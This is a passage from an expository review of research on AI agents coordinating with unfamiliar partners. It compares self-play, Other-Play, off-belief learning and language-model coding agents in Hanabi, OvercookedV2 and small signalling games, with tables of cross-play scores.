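| Games that bombed out | 85% | 45% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 3 | 15 |

The bots tied on the other two decks. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004, which matches a binomial test that leaves out the ties. Counting the ties as losses for Other-Play would raise the p-value to about 0.02, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.

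The scores include points from lost games. Under strict scoring, which counts those games as zero, the Other-Play bot could have averaged at most 13.75, because it bombed out in nine of its 20 games. The self-play bot could have averaged at most 3.75.

The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents from other seeds but lost 17 of 20 games with people. A cross-play matrix would not have shown most of what went wrong at the board game club.

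The test is weaker evidence for Other-Play itself. It compared one bot of each kind, and the bots came from different rounds of training, so they differed in more than the relabelling of colours. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives 15 as the best average any rule-based program had reached with people, and 17 as the average for pairs of people on hanab.live. The Other-Play bot was therefore about as good a partner as the best rule-based program, though the comparison is rough because the tests involved different players.

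People may still not enjoy playing with such an agent. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, describe experiments by Siu and colleagues in which people reacted badly to an agent with excellent cross-play scores and strongly preferred another partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, report that people score the same with rule-based programs and Other-Play agents but much prefer the rule-based ones. Their reasons included a lack of trust and of mutual understanding.

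### Partners built to resemble people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built artificial partners from records of human play. They collected 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-group conventions, a published system of hints and responses. They then made two bots for the two-player game in two stages:

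1. A network learned to predict what the human player did next in each recorded situation. This is called behavioural cloning.
2. The network then trained in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the choices it had learned from people.

The second stage minimises

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the imitator's choices

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how closely the bot must stick to human play. (It has nothing to do with the λ in IPPO's score estimates.) The second stage is necessary because a pure imitator has no idea what to do once a game leaves familiar territory. The two imitators scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies. After the extra training, the bots did so in at most 0.1% of games, and they averaged 22.55 and 22.97.

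Self-play could also have given the bots private habits, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether they still played like people. Each bot's top-ranked move matched the person's in 63% of unseen situations, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitators. The person's move was among the bot's top four 95% of the time. The bots gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

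Nobody had tested the bots against real people when the paper appeared. In the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, no team scored below 13 and the average score was 23.37. If the full collection is similar, the bots learned to imitate practised players whose games went well.

The second test partner is the Will-Hanabi bot, written by the Hanabi community. Chirra and colleagues set it to follow level 1 of the H-group conventions, which specifies in some detail what a hint means. A player's oldest card without a hint is called the "chop", and the player discards it next. A hint that touches the chop may be a warning to save that card, for example because it is a 5. Most other hints mean that the partner should play one card, usually the leftmost of the newly touched cards.

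Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, the yellow stack 4 and the purple stack 2. One player hints 4s, and the hint touches a single card that is not the chop. The partner should conclude that it is a red, green or blue 4, because those are the only 4s that can be played now. If an agent gave the same hint merely to describe a purple 4, the partner would play the card and the team would lose a life.

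### Agents that agree with each other but not with people

Chirra and colleagues paired both kinds of partner with agents from earlier work, including the IPPO agents that Forkel and colleagues had trained with low and high entropy coefficients. They tested four agents per method, with 1,024 games per pairing and strict scoring.

| Training method | Self-play | Other seeds | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
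|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IPPO, low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy, which had nearly solved cross-play between seeds, again makes them compatible, but the agents do no better with partners that play like people. The score falls by two points with the human-like bots and rises by half a point with the Will-Hanabi bot. Both changes are small enough to be chance, since the standard errors for the low-entropy agents are 1.54 and 0.48.

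If Chirra and colleagues calculated their errors in the usual way, the four low-entropy agents' scores with the human-like bots have a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with only about 0.2 for the four high-entropy agents. Some low-entropy training runs happen to suit human play better than others, while the high-entropy runs all do about equally poorly.

Off-belief learning does much better with the human-like bots. Dizdarević and colleagues had already found this with one set of published level-4 weights. These averaged 21.04 with the bots, close to the 22.76 the bots scored with themselves. In the same test, Other-Play averaged 13.91 and ordinary IPPO averaged 10.16. Half of the Other-Play agent's games scored 19 or more, so its low average must come from games that ended in zero.

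Off-belief learning probably succeeds because it starts from the literal content of hints and then learns that partners tend to hint playable cards. People do both. But the level-6 agents score almost five points less with the human-like bots than the level-4 agents do, even though the level-6 agents agree slightly better with one another. This may be because higher levels rely more on convention, but the two sets of agents also used different learning algorithms, so the level may not be the cause.

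None of the four methods works with the Will-Hanabi bot, though policies that language models wrote from the published conventions scored up to 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 it scores with a copy of itself. The human-like bots learned from thousands of players with varied habits, and their networks take a partner's earlier moves into account. These two features probably make them better able to handle unfamiliar play than a program with fixed rules.

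The same gap appears in larger teams. Chirra and colleagues tested IPPO agents whose cross-play scores were 24.59, 24.43 and 23.60 with three, four and five players. The averages fell to 7.18, 8.85 and 11.94 in teams with the Will-Hanabi bot.

### Agents trained by other methods

Unfamiliar partners can also be agents trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen tested whether a high score with agents from the same method predicts a high score with agents from different ones. They gathered 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine training methods and paired each with every other, for almost 41 million games in all.

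They also tried their own method, Any-Play. At the start of each training game, one player receives a random number and earns a bonus if its partner can work out the number from how that player plays. The first player therefore learns many distinct styles, and the partner learns to cope with all of them. Only the partner takes part in the tests.

The last column of the table covers partners from three plain self-play methods, one of which is SAD.

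| Training method | Own copy | Same method | Other methods | Plain self-play methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

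When the auxiliary task is already in use, adding Other-Play improves scores between seeds of the same method but does not change scores with other methods. High entropy showed the same pattern. Other-Play did raise plain SAD's score with other methods, from 7.3 to 12.2, so agreement between seeds and agreement with other methods can improve together. Across the nine methods, though, the correlation between the two was only 0.24.

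Off-belief learning scores lowest of these approaches when paired with agents trained by other methods, even though it scores highest with human-like partners. An agent that expects hints to be roughly literal can play with people, who mostly hint cards that are worth playing, but it will misunderstand a partner that hints blue to get a card discarded. An agent's compatibility therefore depends on which unfamiliar partners it plays with, so a single "score with unfamiliar partners" can be misleading.

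Lucas and Allen acknowledge that scores from one collection of partners can't be compared with scores from another. In their collection, 74 of the 104 agents taken from earlier work came from one family that used SAD, which off-belief learning does not use. Any-Play's lead over the other methods is modest, and even its agents averaged only 7.4 with the plain self-play agents.

### What it costs to learn a new partner's conventions

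An agent that fails in its first game with a partner might still learn from the experience. Nekoei and colleagues measured how long this takes in Hanabi. They kept the partner's policy fixed and let the other agent go on training with it, using partners from several methods. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points lost along the way:

regret after T games = T × best possible score − total points scored

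If the best possible score is 25, and an agent averages 5 points over 100 games and 20 over the next 100, its regret is (20 × 100) + (5 × 100) = 2,500. Regret combines the effects of a poor start and slow improvement, so Nekoei and colleagues also report scores at different stages.

Adapting took a very large number of games. The paper refers to millions of interaction samples in some places and millions of games in others, and concludes that no method adapts well in fewer than thousands of games, even with careful tuning. These figures may differ partly because some count turns and others count games. The human games that Dizdarević and colleagues released last about 65 turns, so a million turns is about 15,000 games. Even 1,000 games, at twenty minutes each, would take a human partner more than 300 hours.

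Methods that do well in cross-play had no clear advantage in adapting to new partners. With the most varied set of partners, off-belief learning and independent Q-learning started from the same score. Q-learning was ahead after 20,000 games, but off-belief learning had overtaken it by 200,000. Two plain self-play methods also adapted better than their Other-Play versions. Training an agent not to depend on private conventions apparently doesn't teach it to learn a partner's conventions.

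These figures come from continuing ordinary training with a new partner. None of the agents had learned how to adapt quickly, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of games played in parallel made a large difference. The partners didn't adapt, whereas two people usually adapt to each other.

Recorded games can replace some of this practice. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an imitator on the 1,858 games they released, then trained an agent to be a good partner for it. The agent averaged 19.41 with the human-like bots, although the imitator itself scored only 2.12. The agent still did worse than off-belief learning, which used no human data. When they used an imitator trained on the full collection instead, the agent's average rose to 22.59.

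### Who has to use the method?

Researchers in zero-shot coordination can reply that most of these tests measure an ability they never promised. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their agents need to work well only with others "optimized for the zero-shot setting". Dizdarević and colleagues make the same distinction, and call play with partners that may not have used the same method ad-hoc teamplay.

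The reply is reasonable but limited. If every car maker adopts the same method and their cars avoid each other, it doesn't matter that an outsider would find their habits strange. No method could work out the H-group conventions from the rules of Hanabi, and a strong player who had never read them would also struggle to play with the Will-Hanabi bot.

But pedestrians and human drivers have not adopted the method, and coordination with people was one of the original reasons for the research. Hu and colleagues offered cross-play as an easy first check of coordination with people, but Chirra and colleagues' evidence suggests that a cross-play score of 24.43 gave no advantage over 15.63 with human-like partners.

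The check can fail even as a minimum requirement, because an agent can learn to play well with a particular outsider without playing well with agents like itself. One of the Rainbow agents trained only with Piers, the best of the hand-written programs. It scored 15.21 with Piers but 4.17 with a copy of itself.

The reply also replaces one coordination problem with another, because designers who can't agree on a convention must now agree on a training method. High-entropy training, Other-Play and off-belief learning all have sensible arguments behind them, but Lucas and Allen's results suggest that agents trained with different methods can coordinate as badly as agents that learned different conventions. Hu and colleagues' argument for Other-Play therefore doesn't help a designer whose partner chose off-belief learning.

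Chirra and colleagues, including Jakob Foerster, a co-author of the 2020 paper, argue that the usual formulation of the problem is too narrow because it leaves out how people often coordinate. People agree on conventions beforehand, without ever training together. Players on hanab.live read the H-group rules, and amateur footballers decide who will go in goal. Agents could do the same if their designers gave them the conventions in words.

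## Do agents built from language models fail in the same way?

Agents built from large language models learn a game by reading its rules. They skip the long training in which, by chance, a red hint comes to mean "play" in one run and a blue hint does in another. The models have also learned from much of the same text, so they might bring the same conventions to a game they have never played together.

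Hayler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the events so far, and chooses one move at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both roles. The program is like the policy from one training run, so researchers can measure cross-play by pairing programs from separate runs. A text agent has no joint plan for the two roles, so even two copies of the same agent can misunderstand each other.

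### Shared text as a source of agreement

People often coordinate through a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. When two strangers must name the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions of this kind, which people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

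agreement = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here mⱼ is the number of the n players who chose answer j. If six of ten players choose one answer and four choose another, agreement is (30 + 12) / 90, or 47%.

When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured central options and missed cultural cues. Asking them for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above. Models from the same family agreed much more than a mixed group did. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

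Shared language also helps in Hint-Guess, a game Hayler and colleagues used. One player must point out a card in a partner's hand by showing one of their own. Text agents did about as well as people, choosing a matching or similar card where possible. Code agents did poorly, because many sorted the cards alphabetically and matched them by position.

The same alphabetical habit can help or hurt, depending on the payoffs. In a two-player form of Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player, who also holds a card, sees this action and replies. If both play B, they are guaranteed 8 points. In one version, two conventions are worth 10 points: A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Code agents mostly chose the alphabetical convention and averaged 9.53 with programs from other models. In the original version, only the reverse convention always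 earns 10. Some agents still used alphabetical order, and the average between models was 6.48, below the guaranteed 8.

### Opposite codes that both seem natural

Cat and Dog has no code that everyone finds obvious. In Hayler and colleagues' version, revealing the animal earns the pair 5 points, so Alice does better on average by signalling with the light only if her partner is more than 75% likely to share her code.

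Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that nothing favoured either code, but then reasoned that "light on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention", because a light could be a warning about a dog. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself but badly with other models.

Other text agents had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for both animals, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was. It averaged −0.75 points when paired with a copy of itself, whereas a self-play agent would have understood its own copy's signal, and 53% of its games ended with zero points or fewer. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually revealed the animal.

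Renaming the signals changed how the models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. When "on" and "off" became a red light and a blue light, GPT models revealed the animal more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to bail out.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then revealed the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. Signalling to a copy is justified only if the model uses the same code in both roles. GPT-5.2 acted as if it had such a code, but using the same signal for both animals gave its partner no way to tell which one it was.

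*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also told 13 models that their partner was a copy, but used a wider range of one-round games. Results were scored from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above zero in nearly all the two-player games. Several smaller models did well when the players had to match, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different actions. Copies that reason alike tend to choose the same action, which helps only when the players have to match. Because every model was told that its partner was a copy, the results don't show whether knowing this helped.

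### Programs written in one pass

Hayler and colleagues tested code agents on nine small games, using Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The instructions asked for programs that would work with independently written partners. Each model wrote its program in a single pass and could not test it. These are the average scores in six of the games:

| Game | Own copy | Same model, another run | Different model |
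|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ten rounds, scrambled signals | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

The gap in Cat and Dog closely resembles the one in self-play. Some programs paired "on" with the cat because they put both first in their lists. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which paired "off" with the cat. In Narrow Tunnel, where two players must pass each other at a narrow point, some programs let the player on the left go first and others let the player on the right go first.

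In the ten-round signalling game, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the correct lever is blue or red. One Grok program followed the order in the prompt, so a square meant blue. A Gemini program used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. A DeepSeek program used the shapes to show whether the correct lever had changed since the previous round. The players could have earned 50 points by revealing the lever every time, which is twice the average score when players from different models were paired.

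Runs of the same model can also agree on conventions that other models don't share. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with programs from its other runs but −3.03 with programs from other models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs averaged 10 and −1.63. Each same-model average comes from only three pairs of programs, but the Rainbow agents showed the same pattern in Hanabi.

Agents sometimes scored lower in self-play than in cross-play. In a game with five levers whose labels differ between the players, Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 with their own copies and 9.18 with programs from its other runs. Two players who both copy their partner's last choice can keep swapping levers, while two players with different rules may settle on the same one.

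Hayler and colleagues then added a short "coordination-friendly definition" to the instructions, which told agents to avoid arbitrary codes and arbitrary roles. In Cat and Dog, the average score for pairs of code agents from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, close to the 5 points for revealing the animal. But the definition can make agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, the average score of Grok's text agent with its own copy fell from 95.8 to 50 when the definition was added, because the agent revealed the lever in every round and never built up a code.

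### Programs revised through self-play

On 30 November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published much better results with newer models. Their coding agents had up to two hours to edit files, run their programs and revise them. The agents were instructed to aim for high scores with independently written partners, but the only official test score they received was for self-play. Each run started from scratch, with differently worded instructions and no access to the other runs. The finished program then played without using the language model.

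In the OvercookedV2 kitchens, the agents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly as well when paired with programs from their other runs as with copies of themselves. The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores between six runs. Its second column gives the best cross-play score of the six reinforcement-learning methods compared.

| Kitchen | Best reinforcement learning | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
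|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Paid button, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Paid button, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Feedback, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Feedback, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

In the simple kitchen where pressing the button loses points, ordinary self-play agents score 154 with their own copies, more than either coding agent. Part of the difference may arise because the coding agents press the button, while the self-play agents rely on a private code. The gap between self-play and cross-play also remains in the wide feedback kitchen, where Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with their own copies and 120 with programs from its other runs.

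In the nine-card version of Yokai with the memory aid, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In the 16-card version, which ordinary self-play agents could not learn, both models averaged 8.0.

Programs from different companies' models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs from different models beat the best earlier score for cross-play between runs of a single method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall, though some other pairs scored well below their self-play level.

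Many of these programs learn a partner's code during the game. In one Claude Fable 5.1 program for the wide feedback kitchen, the cook considers 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and facing direction mean, including that neither means anything. It updates the probability of each hypothesis as it makes deliveries. In another program, the informed player tries a different arrangement of markers if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts the wrong soup.

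Although the official score came only from self-play, the agents could also write their own test partners and practise with programs unlike their own. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote some partners that used different codes and some that moved at half speed, and it changed its program when the program and a partner misread each other's signals. It still could not make the program work with a partner whose code depended on the number of markers.

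### Human conventions in Hanabi

Coding agents do less well in Hanabi, where ordinary networks trained with high entropy average 24.43 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suggest that a hand-written program has difficulty tracking everything players can infer about the hidden cards over a long game. They tested the agents with and without a written guide to level 1 of the H-group conventions, and also paired them with the human-like bots and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows those conventions.

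| Two-player agent | Own copy | Other runs | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
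| Network guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Even without the guide, both models score at least twice as high with the Will-Hanabi bot as the reinforcement-learning agents, none of which reaches 6. Their original training text probably helps, since models in a separate test could recall most of the conventions. The guide raises both scores further, but weaker models struggle to turn it into a working program. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 with the guide.

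The last two rows show a hybrid method. A neural network learns through self-play with high entropy, but also pays a penalty when its choices differ from those of the written program:

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

The program steers the network towards the human conventions, and the network learns to use them well through self-play. The network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program scores 0.20 points lower in self-play than one given high-entropy training alone, but it scores 21.97 instead of 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Choosing a convention that people use therefore barely lowers the self-play score in Hanabi, but ordinary self-play does not reward the network for choosing one.

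The hybrid networks also learn the finesse, the indirect hint that players on hanab.live use. Chirra and colleagues looked for simple finesses in three-player games. Ordinary IPPO agents never completed one, while the network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program completed 45% of them and the Will-Hanabi bot completed 48%.

### What the agents are told to maximise

In the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, Chirra and colleagues told one set of agents to maximise only their self-play score and another to work with strangers, keeping the models, tools and time limit the same. More capable models scored higher in cross-play when told to work with strangers. When told to maximise self-play, they scored higher in self-play and had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

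Both sets of agents came from the same models, trained on the same text, so shared text can't explain the agreement by itself. The more capable models were better at finding specialised codes when these raised the score, and at writing programs for unfamiliar partners when instructed to.

The two goals also came with different ways of choosing the final program. The researchers kept the program with the highest measured score under the self-play goal, but under the cross-play goal the model picked the one it judged most likely to work with strangers. Some of the effect may come from this difference in selection and not from how the model wrote the programs. Ordinary self-play training resembles selection by score, because it keeps whatever raises an agent's score with a copy of itself.

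### Why the two studies disagree

The stated goal can't explain why the earlier code agents did so badly, since Hayler and colleagues also told them to write programs that would play with strangers. The two studies differed in their models, their games and the chance to revise. To separate the effect of the model from that of revision, Chirra and colleagues asked three newer models to write programs in a single pass and compared these with programs from the full process. The table shows the programs' cross-play scores, averaged over the six OvercookedV2 kitchens.

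| Model | One pass | After revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −40 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 152 | 170 |

Both the model and revision affect performance. GPT-6 Astra did better in one pass than GPT-5.6 Luna did after revision. Luna's one-pass average is so low mainly because it scored −346 in one kitchen. Across all ten settings, including Hanabi and Yokai, revision improved on the single-pass program in 25 of 30 comparisons. Coding tools were not enough without feedback, since the first program an agent submitted for testing beat the single-pass version in only eight comparisons.

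The remaining difference is between the games. A Cat and Dog player gets one chance, so even a clever program can't learn what the light means. A game in the feedback kitchens lasts 400 steps, and the cooks can learn from each delivery whether they understood each other. Chirra and colleagues did not test their coding agents on Cat and Dog, so their results don't show that the newer models would avoid an arbitrary code in that game.

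Hayler and colleagues tried some newer models as text agents in Cat and Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol used the light in 89% to 95% of trials, depending on how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 5 never revealed the animal with low reasoning effort, but did so in 74% of trials with high effort. Sol also wrote programs that did well in OvercookedV2, so success there doesn't guarantee a safe choice in Cat and Dog. Running the full coding process on the nine small games would be the clearest way to settle the disagreement.

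### Had the models seen the benchmarks?

A model that had read about OvercookedV2 might write a good program from memory. Chirra and colleagues checked for this by asking four models about the benchmark. None could draw a layout exactly, though the two Claude models could name all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any or explain what made them difficult, yet its programs beat all the reinforcement-learning methods in cross-play in every kitchen.

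This is good evidence against simple recall, though a model may use material from its training data without being able to identify the source. Chirra and colleagues therefore designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook.

| Agent | Block Grid, self-play / cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play / cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary IPPO | 90 / 31 | 80 / 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 / 66 | 81 / 77 |
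| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 / 64 | 80 / 75 |

The models can't have memorised solutions to these layouts, so that can't be why their programs work together. They may still share general habits from their training text, such as how to divide work in a kitchen or what to try when a partner seems confused. Chirra and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that people also rely on shared knowledge when they work with strangers. Giving each agent different names for the actions and ingredients would help show how much the programs depend on shared language.
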